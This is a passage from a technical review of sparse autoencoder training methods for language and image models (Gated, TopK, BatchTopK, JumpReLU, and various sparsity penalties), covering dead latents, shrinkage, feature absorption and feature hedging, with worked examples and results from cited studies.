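The first term trains the size path and the atoms. The second is the L1 penalty, which applies only to positive gate values. On its own it would push all of them to zero, so the third term penalises the error in x̂*, a reconstruction made from these gate values. x̂* uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so this term cannot change the atoms. The gate values still shrink, but the final reconstruction does not use them. In an ablation, letting the third term update the atoms made the results worse.

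Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with ordinary L1-trained SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. A Gated SAE needs 50% more compute per training step, so they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents. Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss at a given L0 in all but one case, which was among the MLP outputs and residual-stream activations of Gemma-7B. They often needed only half as many active latents to recover the same amount of loss. For Gated SAEs, γ was close to 1 on the one-layer model and Pythia-2.8B. For ordinary SAEs, it was below 1 and fell further as λ increased.

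Correcting the sizes accounted for less than half of the improvement. When the researchers froze an ordinary SAE and trained only a new scale and bias for each latent's size, shrinkage disappeared, but the SAE still performed much worse than the Gated SAE. They conclude that the Gated SAE learns better encoder and decoder directions.

The evidence that Gated SAEs learn better atoms is weaker. When a greedy search replaced the encoders in finding codes for each dictionary, the best Gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best ordinary one, which came from an SAE with an L0 of about 100. Surprisingly, dictionaries from SAEs with an L0 of about 100 beat those from SAEs with an L0 of about 10 even when the search could use only ten atoms. A strong L1 penalty therefore seems to make the atoms worse as well as the latents. Someone who needs only good atoms, for example for steering,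 might do nearly as well with a weak L1 penalty as with a Gated SAE.

Human raters found the two designs about equally interpretable. Twelve raters, all authors or colleagues, judged 342 latents as interpretable (2 points), maybe interpretable (1) or uninterpretable (0), mostly without knowing which SAE each came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and a one-sided test for this advantage was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The advantage was 0.40 points for MLP outputs and close to zero at the other two sites, though the result at a single site could be partly chance. Raters concentrated on each latent's strongest activations, so the study provides little evidence about the weak ones, where the two encoders differ most.

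Gated SAEs can be difficult to train. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) reports training them with 32,768 latents on activations from three places in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. In the worst case highlighted, with an L0 of about 121 on SmolLM3-3B, 84% of the latents were dead. On Pythia-1B's MLP outputs, raising λ first reduced L0 to about 14, but raising it further increased L0 to about 20, in all three runs. The paper's own version allows negative latents, as classical sparse coding does, so one atom can represent two opposite directions. With half as many latents, it had far fewer dead ones and a similar fit. But in a blinded check, the two signs of a latent rarely had identifiable opposite meanings.

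### Convexity and the number of active latents

The main theoretical advantage of L1 is that the best code is easy to find for a fixed dictionary. Both ‖x − zD‖² and λ‖z‖₁ are convex in z, so their sum has no local minimum that is worse than the global one. A simple algorithm for non-negative codes repeats the step

z ← ReLU(z + 2η(x − zD)Dᵀ − ηλ),

which moves z a small distance η down the gradient of the squared error and then applies soft thresholding. With a small enough η, it converges to the minimum from any starting point. A limit on the number of active latents has no such guarantee, which is why Rajamanoharan and colleagues had to use a greedy search.

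This advantage is smaller for SAEs, because their training problem is not convex in the encoder and decoder weights, with or without L1. The L1 penalty is still useful because it has a nonzero gradient wherever a latent is active, whereas a count of active latents has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

In toy models, L1-trained SAEs also tend to settle at the true number of active concepts over a wide range of penalty weights. Soft thresholding may explain this. Suppose every active concept has strength 1, and interference never raises an inactive latent above 0.1. Any λ between 0.2 and 2 then puts the threshold between 0.1 and 1, so exactly the right latents stay active. A researcher would not need to know the correct L0 in advance, whereas choosing k for TopK requires knowing it.

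This depends on a gap between weak concepts and interference. In Bal's toy model, concept strengths range uniformly from 0 to 1, so there is no gap, and L0 fell from 14.7 to 4.4 as λ rose from 0.003 to 0.1, while the average input contained only 1.6 concepts. A stronger penalty might have brought L0 closer to 1.6, but L0 showed no sign of levelling off within the range tested.

Even with the right number of active latents, the latents may not represent the right concepts. Merging a general concept with a specific one in a single latent can lower the L1 penalty, which is one cause of the feature absorption that *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes.

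Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty weight on real activations and found a smooth trade-off between L0 and reconstruction error, with no bend to suggest a natural choice of weight. They regard this as some evidence that there is no single correct sparse decomposition. It could also mean that concept strengths in a language model vary too continuously for any threshold to separate them from interference.

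## Fixed budgets and penalties that count active latents

An L0 penalty adds the same amount to the loss for each active latent, however large its activation. It therefore avoids the shrinkage that L1 causes, but it has no useful gradient. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU address this problem in different ways.

### Hard thresholding

Suppose again that an activation contains a single concept at strength a, along an atom of length 1. The objective for its latent is now

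(a − z)² + λ · [z ≠ 0],

where the bracket equals 1 if z is not zero and 0 if it is. Setting z to 0 costs a². If z is not zero, the penalty is λ whatever its value, so the best choice is z = a, which has no error and costs λ. The solution is therefore to keep a whole if a² exceeds λ and to set it to zero otherwise. This rule is called hard thresholding.

The table compares it with soft thresholding, with both thresholds at 0.25 (λ = 0.5 for L1 and λ = 0.0625 for L0).

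| True value | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With L1 penalty | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 9.75 |
| With L0 penalty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |

With hard thresholding, raising the threshold removes more interference without shrinking the values of the latents that stay active. The drawback is that a latent's value jumps at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, when the input *a* rises from 0.249 to 0.251, soft thresholding changes the latent from 0 to 0.001, but hard thresholding changes it from 0 to 0.251.

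The jump also makes training difficult. Lowering a latent from 0.3 to 0.29 does not change the number of active latents, so the slope of the penalty is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. Gradient descent would behave as if the penalty were absent, however large λ is.

### TopK

The encoder of a TopK SAE gives every latent a score, keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the squared error alone, with no sparsity penalty, and the gradient flows through the latents that were kept. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed this design in 2013, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* applied it to language models.

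TopK applies a hard threshold that varies by token. With k = 2, it zeroes a score of 0.4 when the token's other scores are 3, 2 and 0.3, but keeps it when they are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. Researchers can set L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it, but every token gets the same number of latents, however simple or complex the token is.

A latent that is never among the k largest receives no gradient and stays dead. In one test with 2 million latents, up to 90% died when the researchers took no countermeasures. Their main remedy is an auxiliary loss. They flag a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. At each step they compute the error that the SAE leaves, e = x − x̂, and let the highest-scoring dead latents (typically 512 of them) produce a reconstruction ê of that error. The training loss becomes

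‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²,

with α usually 1/32. The dead latents therefore learn directions that the active ones miss, at about 10% more compute. The researchers also start each latent's encoder weights parallel to its atom. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in their SAE with 16 million latents.

On GPT-2 Small, with 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower squared error at a given L0 than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, and about the same as Gated SAEs. Its advantage over ReLU SAEs grew with dictionary size and was larger when measured by the network's loss than by squared error. As with Gated SAEs, removing shrinkage explains only part of the advantage. Refitting the values of the ReLU SAEs' active latents improved their fit, but TopK's was still better.

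The same study compared interpretability using an automatic method that explains a latent by short token patterns. The method takes a text that activates the latent, finds the shortest ending of that text that still activates it, and checks which tokens in that ending can be replaced without deactivating the latent. On new text, recall was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK as for ReLU latents at a similar L0, while precision was at worst about 10% lower. This suggests that TopK removes many weak activations that don't fit the pattern. The result applies only to simple latents, since token patterns can't describe a topic or a tone. TopK latents also generally predicted labels better than ReLU latents in 61 classification tasks.

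A larger k made token patterns less accurate as explanations but improved the classification results. Both measures use single latents, so neither is enough to determine which k is better.

TopK SAEs also become specialised to the k used in training. If a researcher keeps more latents afterwards, the reconstruction improves slightly at first and then gets much worse. The scores below the cutoff had no effect on the training loss, so training did not make them useful. Training on the sum of two losses, one with k latents and one with 4k latents at an eighth of the weight, fixes this but gives a slightly worse fit at k.

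### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number of active latents vary between tokens. They keep the n × k largest scores across a batch of n tokens.

Suppose a batch has two tokens, with scores (3, 2, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), and k is 2. TopK keeps 3 and 2 for the first token and 0.5 and 0.3 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest scores in the batch, which are 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.4. The average L0 is still 2, but the first token now has three active latents and the second has one. If the atoms are perpendicular and the scores are the true strengths, the total squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped scores. This is 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.17 for TopK and 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10 for BatchTopK.

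A token's code would now depend on which other tokens are in its batch, which is awkward when someone wants to interpret it. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the shared budget with a single threshold,

θ = E[min{zᵢⱼ : zᵢⱼ > 0}],

the smallest latent kept in a batch, averaged over many batches. In the example, that smallest latent is 0.4.

"BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders" compares SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B with 16, 32 or 64 active latents on average. BatchTopK had a lower squared error than TopK in nearly all settings. It gave some tokens a single latent and others more than 80. Tokens that mark the start of a text were among those with very few. BatchTopK did better than JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small at every sparsity level. On Gemma-2-2B, it had a lower squared error than JumpReLU but raised the network's loss more, except with 16 active latents. The comparison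 may be unfair to JumpReLU, because all the SAEs trained on 1 billion tokens and JumpReLU thresholds can take that long to settle.

Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether BatchTopK's latents are as interpretable as TopK's, but they expect them to be because the designs are so similar. That is plausible, although on some tokens BatchTopK keeps latents that TopK would have left out, and these might not be interpretable.

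### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θⱼ and learns it during training. If πⱼ is the encoder's score for latent j, then

zⱼ = πⱼ if πⱼ > θⱼ, and 0 otherwise.

Gated SAEs compute the same function but learn it through an L1 penalty. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, instead minimise the L0 objective itself,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀.

For a single input, a tiny change in θⱼ almost never changes the code, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, however, because a slightly higher threshold silences the latent on a small fraction of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the slope of the average loss with respect to θⱼ is

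(E[Iⱼ | πⱼ = θⱼ] − λ) · pⱼ(θⱼ).

Here pⱼ(θⱼ) is the density of scores at the threshold, which determines how many inputs the change affects. For each of those inputs, silencing the latent lowers the penalty by λ but raises the squared error by about Iⱼ. If the error rises by less than λ on average, the slope is negative and training raises the threshold. In the example with one concept, silencing a latent at the threshold raises the error by θ², so the threshold stops moving at θ = √λ, the value given by the hard thresholding rule.

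To estimate the slope from a batch, they use a straight-through estimator. The SAE computes its code with the real jump, but when calculating gradients it replaces the derivative of the jump with an invented one. Their pseudo-derivatives with respect to θⱼ are

−1/ε for the count of active latents, and −θⱼ/ε for the latent's value,

if πⱼ lies within ε/2 of θⱼ. Otherwise both are zero. With a threshold of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, only inputs with scores between 0.45 and 0.55 affect the threshold.

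The width ε is called the bandwidth. If it is too small, few inputs fall inside the window and the estimate is noisy. If it is too large, the estimate is biased, because inputs well away from the threshold are counted as if they were on it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that ε = 0.001 worked well on normalised activations. The penalty's gradient reaches only the thresholds, so the encoder weights and atoms learn from the squared error alone, as with TopK.

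The main experiments used SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on activations from three layers of Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens. At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs raised the network's loss less than Gated SAEs did, and the same amount as TopK SAEs or slightly less. They had few dead latents without an auxiliary loss and didn't need to sort the scores.

Both JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. An L1 penalty grows with activation strength, so it discourages latents that fire often and strongly, while a count is the same for strong and weak activations. These frequent latents tended to be less interpretable. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or at most about 80 latents, but 80 of them would account for at least 8 of the fewer than 100 latents active on an average token.

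The interpretability studies found little difference between the designs. Five raters judged 405 latents, shown with examples from the full range of activation strengths, and gave similar ratings to Gated, TopK and JumpReLU. With 135 latents per design, the margin of error on a percentage is about 8 points, which is too large to detect a modest difference. A language model also wrote explanations for 1,000 latents from each SAE and used them to predict the latents' values. The average correlation between predicted and actual values was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, but the variation within each design was much larger. The test was easy because the model made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanations. The averages also combine SAEs with very different L0s.

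Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a mild improvement, which seems right. It fits better than Gated SAEs and is simpler to train, while its advantage over TopK is mainly that it needs less compute.

### Is a jump the right shape?

Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, test the shape of the activation function by letting the SAE learn it. They replace a trained SAE's activation function with a ratio of two polynomials, followed by a step that sets negative values to zero, and then fine-tune the whole SAE while holding L0 at its original value. All latents share the new function, which has 18 coefficients and two scales.

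The learned function started as a ReLU and developed a smooth version of a jump near zero. On Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents, this reduced the squared error by 35%. Fine-tuning with the function fixed as a ReLU reduced it by only 2%, so most of the gain came from the new shape. The same procedure reduced the error by 2% for JumpReLU SAEs and 5% for TopK SAEs, which already had a jump. At this level of sparsity, the jump seems to provide most of the reduction in squared error that a better activation function could offer. The gains over TopK were larger for much denser codes.

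There is almost no evidence about whether the learned function makes latents easier to interpret. Yin and colleagues report that a classifier using the whole dictionary was 93.7% accurate both before and after the change, but they present this only as a check that the features had not become worse. Such a classifier can combine thousands of latents, so it could be accurate even if no single latent were meaningful.

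### Penalties between L1 and L0

Another approach uses a penalty that behaves like a count for large latents but still has a gradient. One family of these penalties raises z to a power below one, as in λ√z. This penalty is very steep near zero and flattens as z grows, so it removes weak latents and hardly shrinks strong ones. With the threshold again at 0.25 (which requires λ = 0.136), true values of 0.5, 2 and 10 become 0.45, 1.98 and 9.99.

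Another family of penalties levels off completely. One example is λ tanh(cz), where tanh(cz) is close to cz for small z and close to 1 for large z. With c = 4, the penalty is 0.38λ for a latent of 0.1, 0.96λ for one of 0.5 and almost exactly λ for one of 2, so it puts almost no pressure on strong latents to shrink. If c is very large, however, the penalty is flat nearly everywhere and its gradient becomes as useless as that of a count.

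These penalties are not convex, so they lack L1's main theoretical advantage. Like L1, they also need a safeguard that stops the model from lowering the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the atoms to compensate.

Anthropic's recipe for JumpReLU SAEs, published in January 2025, uses a tanh penalty. The penalty multiplies each latent by the length of its atom before applying tanh, and its gradient reaches the encoder weights as well as the thresholds. A small extra term raises the scores of latents that stay below their thresholds, to keep them from dying. This recipe is easier to train in practice, and L0 responds to λ much as it does with an L1 penalty. With the original recipe, L0 can stay high and barely respond to λ for the first billion tokens, perhaps because so few scores fall inside the narrow window.

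No single design has become standard in public collections of SAEs. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 Small use TopK, and SAEBench provides both, along with ReLU SAEs trained with L1.

A different kind of penalty depends on the relative sizes of the latents. The squared ratio

(‖z‖₁ / ‖z‖₂)²

equals m for a code with m equal latents and all others zero. For latents of 2, 0.1 and 0.1 it is 2.2²/4.02 = 1.2, although L0 is 3, so it acts as an effective number of active latents. Multiplying the whole code by any number leaves it unchanged, and there is no overall shrinkage. Reducing the ratio lowers the small latents and raises those above ‖z‖₂²/‖z‖₁, which is 1.83 here, so the largest latent grows.

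The ratio can also be used to estimate how much of the network's output changes when one latent is removed, as in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Removing an SAE latent affected an effective 10–14% of output scores over 16 tokens, compared with about 60% for removing a single coordinate of the activation.

### Adding a penalty to TopK

TopK replaced the L1 penalty, but the two can be combined. Jacquier and colleagues tried two penalties on the scores that the encoder produces before TopK selects from them:

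- Off-support L1: the sum of the positive scores that TopK does not select.
- L1/L2 ratio: the ratio of the two norms over all positive scores, without the square.

Unselected scores don't affect the reconstruction, but a latent that often scores just below the cutoff will sometimes rise above it on images that have little to do with its concept. Penalising unselected scores should make these accidental activations rarer, without shrinking the latents that TopK selects.

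Jacquier and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on three image encoders: CLIP and SigLIP2, which learned from images paired with text, and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labelled images. These are the average monosemanticity scores on ImageNet with k = 32, with the explained variance in brackets:

| Image encoder | TopK | With off-support L1 | With L1/L2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.346 (0.776) | 0.474 (0.780) | 0.414 (0.800) |
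| CLIP | 0.498 (0.775) | 0.526 (0.774) | 0.503 (0.777) |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 (0.774) | 0.594 (0.774) | 0.586 (0.775) |

The off-support penalty raised the ViT's score by 37% with no loss of fit. The gains were much smaller for CLIP and almost absent for SigLIP2. The penalty also improved the score in every other setting tested, with larger values of k and on a second dataset, so the direction of the effect is reliable even where it is small.

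The size of the gain is harder to interpret. For each setting, Jacquier and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest monosemanticity score on validation images without worsening reconstruction. They reported the score on separate test images, which avoids the most obvious form of overfitting, but the method was still tuned for this score, while the plain TopK SAE had no comparable parameter to tune. In the settings they plotted, the score improved over a broad range of λ, so the gain doesn't depend on a precise choice of λ.

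They also measured image similarity with the same encoder whose activations the SAE decomposes, whereas Pach and colleagues recommended a separate one. A latent can therefore score well by grouping images that the encoder represents similarly, even if a person would not consider them alike. This may matter most for the ViT, because training on labels tends to make the representations of images in the same class more similar.

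Class purity, which uses human labels, supports the result. The off-support penalty raised the ViT's unweighted purity from 0.24 to 0.38, CLIP's from 0.22 to 0.28 and SigLIP2's from 0.29 to 0.31. But both measures favour narrow latents. With k fixed, the average number of images per latent can't change much, but the penalty could distribute images less evenly, producing many narrow latents and a few very broad ones, which would raise the average score on both measures. Human ratings of randomly chosen latents would be better evidence than either measure.

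Both penalties ignore latents that TopK does not select for any image in the batch. Without this exception, the off-support penalty pushed unused latents towards zero with nothing to bring them back, and the number of dead latents for CLIP rose from 25 to 933. When the L1 penalty also applied to the selected latents, reconstruction worsened much faster as λ rose, and the best monosemanticity score was lower. L1 therefore seems useful for deciding which latents are active but harmful for setting their values, as the design of Gated SAEs also assumes.

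The ratio penalty also concentrates the code on its largest latents, so keeping fewer than k of them after training does less damage. Either penalty removes most of the harm from keeping more than k.

### Features near the cutoff

With a fixed budget, a latent can become inactive even when its own score hasn't changed, because other latents now score higher. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how often latents become inactive when a text is reworded. It defines a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on a paraphrase, given that it is active on the original.

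They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small with three dictionary sizes and three values of k. For rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 with k = 32 to 0.591 with k = 64 and 0.497 with k = 128. Dictionary size made little difference. Squared error improved as k increased, so a researcher who looked only at fit would prefer the SAEs with less reliable latents.

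Surprisingly, a larger budget makes latents less reliable. Huang and colleagues attribute this to scores being more crowded further down the ranking. The last score kept and the first score dropped differed by less than 0.01 on about 10% of texts with k = 32, and on 54% with k = 128. After rewording, latents just above the cutoff disappeared 94% of the time, while those furthest above it disappeared 0.6% of the time. In one example, a rare latent ranked 128th out of the 128 allowed. A paraphrase moved it to 155th, so it was no longer active.

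The fall in average sensitivity may come from added weak activations rather than the loss of stable ones. For example, a latent might fire on 100 texts with a small k and still fire on 65 of them after rewording. With a larger k, it might also fire weakly on another 100 texts, and still fire on 35 of those after rewording. Its sensitivity would drop from 0.65 to 0.50, even though all the original stable activations remain. If this explains the fall, it is a reason to distrust activations close to the cutoff, rather than to choose a small k.

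The measurements also have limitations. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens in a text and applied an SAE trained on single tokens to that average. Such averages may contain many more weak concepts than any one token does, so more latents would compete for the k places. The SAEs were trained on at most 10 million tokens, far fewer than those in the other studies. When k is large, the lowest selected score is often negative, and the latent is then inactive because of the ReLU rather than the budget. Some latents respond to particular words and should become inactive when those words change.

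To fix this, Huang and colleagues add a loss that compares each text with its paraphrase. The loss penalises each latent active on the original unless its score on the paraphrase is safely above the scores of the latents ranked just below the cutoff. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555, and the squared error rose by only 1%. Simply forcing a wider gap at the cutoff lowered sensitivity and quadrupled the error.

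But the repaired latents were also more likely to stay active on unrelated text. Huang and colleagues report that the share of latents retained on a true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, while the gap between true and mismatched paraphrases rose only from 0.238 to 0.248. Retention on mismatched text must therefore have risen from about 0.45 to 0.51, nearly as much as on true paraphrases. Most of the improvement in retention comes from latents staying active more often regardless of the text's meaning. The repair also had little effect on other networks, raising the sensitivity of rare latents by 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and lowering it by 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B.

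JumpReLU would avoid the competition between latents, as would BatchTopK after training, because their thresholds don't depend on the other latents' scores. A small change in wording could still move a latent from just above a fixed threshold to just below it, and its activation would then drop abruptly to zero, as it does with any hard threshold.

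## Why a sparse and accurate dictionary can still mix concepts

Concepts rarely occur independently. When some of them tend to occur together, the dictionary with the lowest loss may have atoms that mix them, even if each concept has its own direction in the network. The sparsity term and the squared error each cause a different kind of mixing, so better optimisation would not remove either kind.

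### How absorption lowers the loss

Suppose a general concept, "dog", lies along (1, 0) and a specific one, "poodle", lies along (0, 1), both with strength 1. Every poodle is a dog, so a poodle's activation is (1, 1), while any other dog's is (1, 0). A dictionary with one atom per concept reconstructs both activations exactly, and the poodle's code has an L0 of 2 and an L1 norm of 2. If we replace the poodle atom with (0.71, 0.71), which points halfway between the two concepts, both reconstructions stay exact. The poodle's code now has a single active latent, with value √2, so its L0 falls to 1 and its L1 norm to 1.41.

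With the second dictionary, the dog latent fires on every dog except poodles, which is an example of feature absorption. An L1 penalty favours absorption, as does a penalty on the number of active latents. If all atoms have length 1, the L1 norm of an exact code is at least the length of the activation, and a single atom pointing along the activation reaches that minimum. TopK has no penalty, but absorption frees one of the k places for another latent, which lowers the squared error.

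An ordinary encoder can produce these codes. If the dog latent's encoder direction is (1, −1), its value is 0 for poodles and 1 for other dogs. Its atom is still (1, 0), so the encoder direction no longer matches the atom.

Absorption requires a hierarchy in which the specific concept never occurs without the general one. If (0, 1) also occurred alone, the second dictionary would need a negative activation of the dog latent to reconstruct it. The best non-negative code would leave a squared error of 0.5.

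Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with four orthogonal concepts in 50 dimensions, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the concepts were independent, an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all of them. When one of the rare concepts occurred only together with the common one, the rare concept's latent absorbed the common concept's direction, and the common concept's latent stopped firing on inputs containing both. For these two concepts, absorption lowers the average L0 from 0.30 to 0.25 and the L1 norm from 0.30 to 0.27.

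### Absorption of first letters

Looking for absorption in a real network requires a general concept whose cases are known in advance. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that ask for a word's first letter, took the activations at the word, and trained a linear classifier (a probe) for each letter. In each of the public Gemma Scope SAEs, they then found the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to each probe. No SAE's latents detected the letters as well as the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, these latents tended to be right when they fired but missed many words. In those with a high L0, they tended to find most of the words but also fired on many that didn't start with the letter.

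One latent in layer 3 fires on words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly as the S latent usually does, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero harmed the model's answer far more than zeroing any other latent. When the researchers first removed the S direction from its atom, zeroing it had little effect, which shows that the latent carries information about the letter as well as the word.

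They calculate the absorption rate for a letter in four steps:

1. Choose the latents that represent the letter. Start with the best one and add more as long as each raises F1 by more than 0.03. This allows for feature splitting, where, for example, one latent covers words with a capital L and another covers words with a small l.
2. Find the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
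3. For each such word, estimate how much zeroing each latent would lower the correct letter's logit relative to the average of the other letters. Count the word as absorbed if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.
4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

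If the probe is right on 1,000 words, the letter's latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those pass the third step, the rate is 6%.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on smaller models. The rate was higher for wider dictionaries and for sparser codes. Their metric probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the letter's own latent still fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already moved the letter information to a later token.

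First letters form an unusually strict hierarchy, since "short" always starts with S, so the absorption rates may not apply to looser concepts. Still, absorption is hard to notice by inspecting a latent, because the texts that activate it most strongly all fit its explanation. This would be a serious problem for anyone relying on a latent to catch every case of deception.

### When one shared atom is cheaper

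Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask how strong a sparsity penalty has to be before it is cheaper to represent a family of concepts by one shared atom than by an atom for each member. The family has a shared direction v of length 1, and member i has the direction v + αrᵢ. The vectors rᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to v and to each other, so α determines how much the members differ. An activation that contains k members is their sum,

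x = kv + α(r₁ + … + rₖ).

The penalty is λ for each active latent. With one atom per member, the reconstruction is exact and the penalty is λk. With a single atom along v, the penalty is only λ, but the reconstruction kv loses the differences between members, which adds a squared error of α²k. The two costs are equal at

λ = α²k/(k − 1),

and the shared atom is cheaper above this boundary.

Suppose an activation contains an apple, a banana and a pear, and α is 0.5. The shared atom gives a lower objective value than separate atoms when λ is above 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. At λ = 0.3, the objective is 0.9 with separate atoms and 1.05 with the shared atom. At λ = 0.5, it is 1.5 with separate atoms and 1.25 with the shared atom. If only one fruit is present, the shared atom never gives the lower value.

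Zhang and colleagues call this absorption, but it differs from the "short" example, where a specific latent takes over the general direction and the reconstruction loses nothing, so any positive λ is enough to cause it. In this case a general atom replaces the specific ones, and the code no longer shows which fruits are present. They acknowledge that their theorem does not cover latents that fail to activate in some of the cases they represent.

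The derivation assumes that all members differ from v by the same amount, that their differences are orthogonal, and that the shared part adds up, so that three fruits together make "fruit" three times as strong. It also compares only two dictionaries. A dictionary with seven atoms, one for each combination of the three fruits, could reconstruct every activation exactly with a single active latent, and would have a lower sparsity penalty than either of them.

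The evidence from trained SAEs is mixed. TopK SAEs on synthetic data switched to the shared atom close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues also preregistered a test on Pythia-160M with 50 families of words. To pass, the correlation between the estimated boundary and a measure of absorption had to be −0.6 or lower, but it was +0.41. They attribute this largely to the absorption measure's dependence on family size, and developed a second measure that compares how well atoms match the shared and specific directions. On new families, the second measure gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. This gives the theory some support, but the boundary estimates use the size of the family rather than the number of members present, and the SAEs use TopK, which has no λ. For now, the formula is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for predicting what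 a real SAE will learn.

### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Squared error can also cause mixing, even without a sparsity penalty. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies SAEs with fewer latents than there are concepts in the data. If the concepts are correlated, such an SAE can reduce its error by adding a little of a missing concept to the atoms it has.

Suppose an SAE has one latent, which equals 1 when concept A is present and 0 otherwise. A second, orthogonal concept B has no latent. Let q₁ be the probability of B when A is present, and q₀ its probability when A is absent. The SAE also adds a fixed bias vector to every reconstruction. The atom and bias that minimise squared error are then given by an ordinary regression of B on A. The bias contains q₀ times B's direction, and the atom contains A's direction plus (q₁ − q₀) times B's direction.

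Suppose A is present in 25% of inputs, and B occurs in 20% of those inputs and no others. The atom is then (1, 0.2). Leaving B out would give a squared error of 0.05, and the mixed atom reduces it to 0.04.

Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent SAEs in four cases like this. The results broadly match the regression:

| Relation between A and B | q₁ | q₀ | Predicted share of B | Result of training |
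|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None in the atom, 0.2 in the bias |
| B occurs only with A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | About a quarter |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative |

In the second case, the trained latent contains slightly more of B than predicted, probably because its encoder also responds to B. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help there, because the latent fires on the same inputs with or without the mixing. A stronger penalty can help with a positive correlation, where an encoder that responds to B makes the latent fire on additional inputs, but not with a negative correlation. SAEs with a latent for each concept recovered the correlated concepts correctly.

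A wider dictionary therefore reduces hedging by giving more concepts their own latents, but increases absorption by creating more specific latents that can absorb general ones.

To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. Any old atoms that had contained parts of the newly represented concepts should then lose those parts. The hedging degree is the average size of the difference between the two sets of old atoms along the directions of the new ones, minus the same quantity for 64 random directions. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for larger ones, but remained above zero even with 65,536. In one case, a new latent responded to links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old atom that lost the most of the new direction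 belonged to a latent for "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

The strong dependence on width is good evidence of hedging, but the small values for wide SAEs are harder to interpret. This is because training noise may lie more along directions that are common in the activations, and new atoms will tend to point in those directions more than random vectors do.

### An L0 that is too low or too high

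A dictionary with enough atoms can still mix concepts if too few of them can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on five orthogonal concepts, of which two were present on average. The first concept was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five concepts, but one with an L0 of 1.8 moved away from the correct dictionary even though training started there. Its atoms for the other four concepts each gained a positive component of the first concept, or a negative component when the correlation was negative.

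This happened because the correct dictionary has a higher error than one that mixes concepts when the code is too sparse. In a larger example with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. Every latent of the trained SAE mixed concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. Anyone choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction at such a low L0 would therefore reject the correct one.

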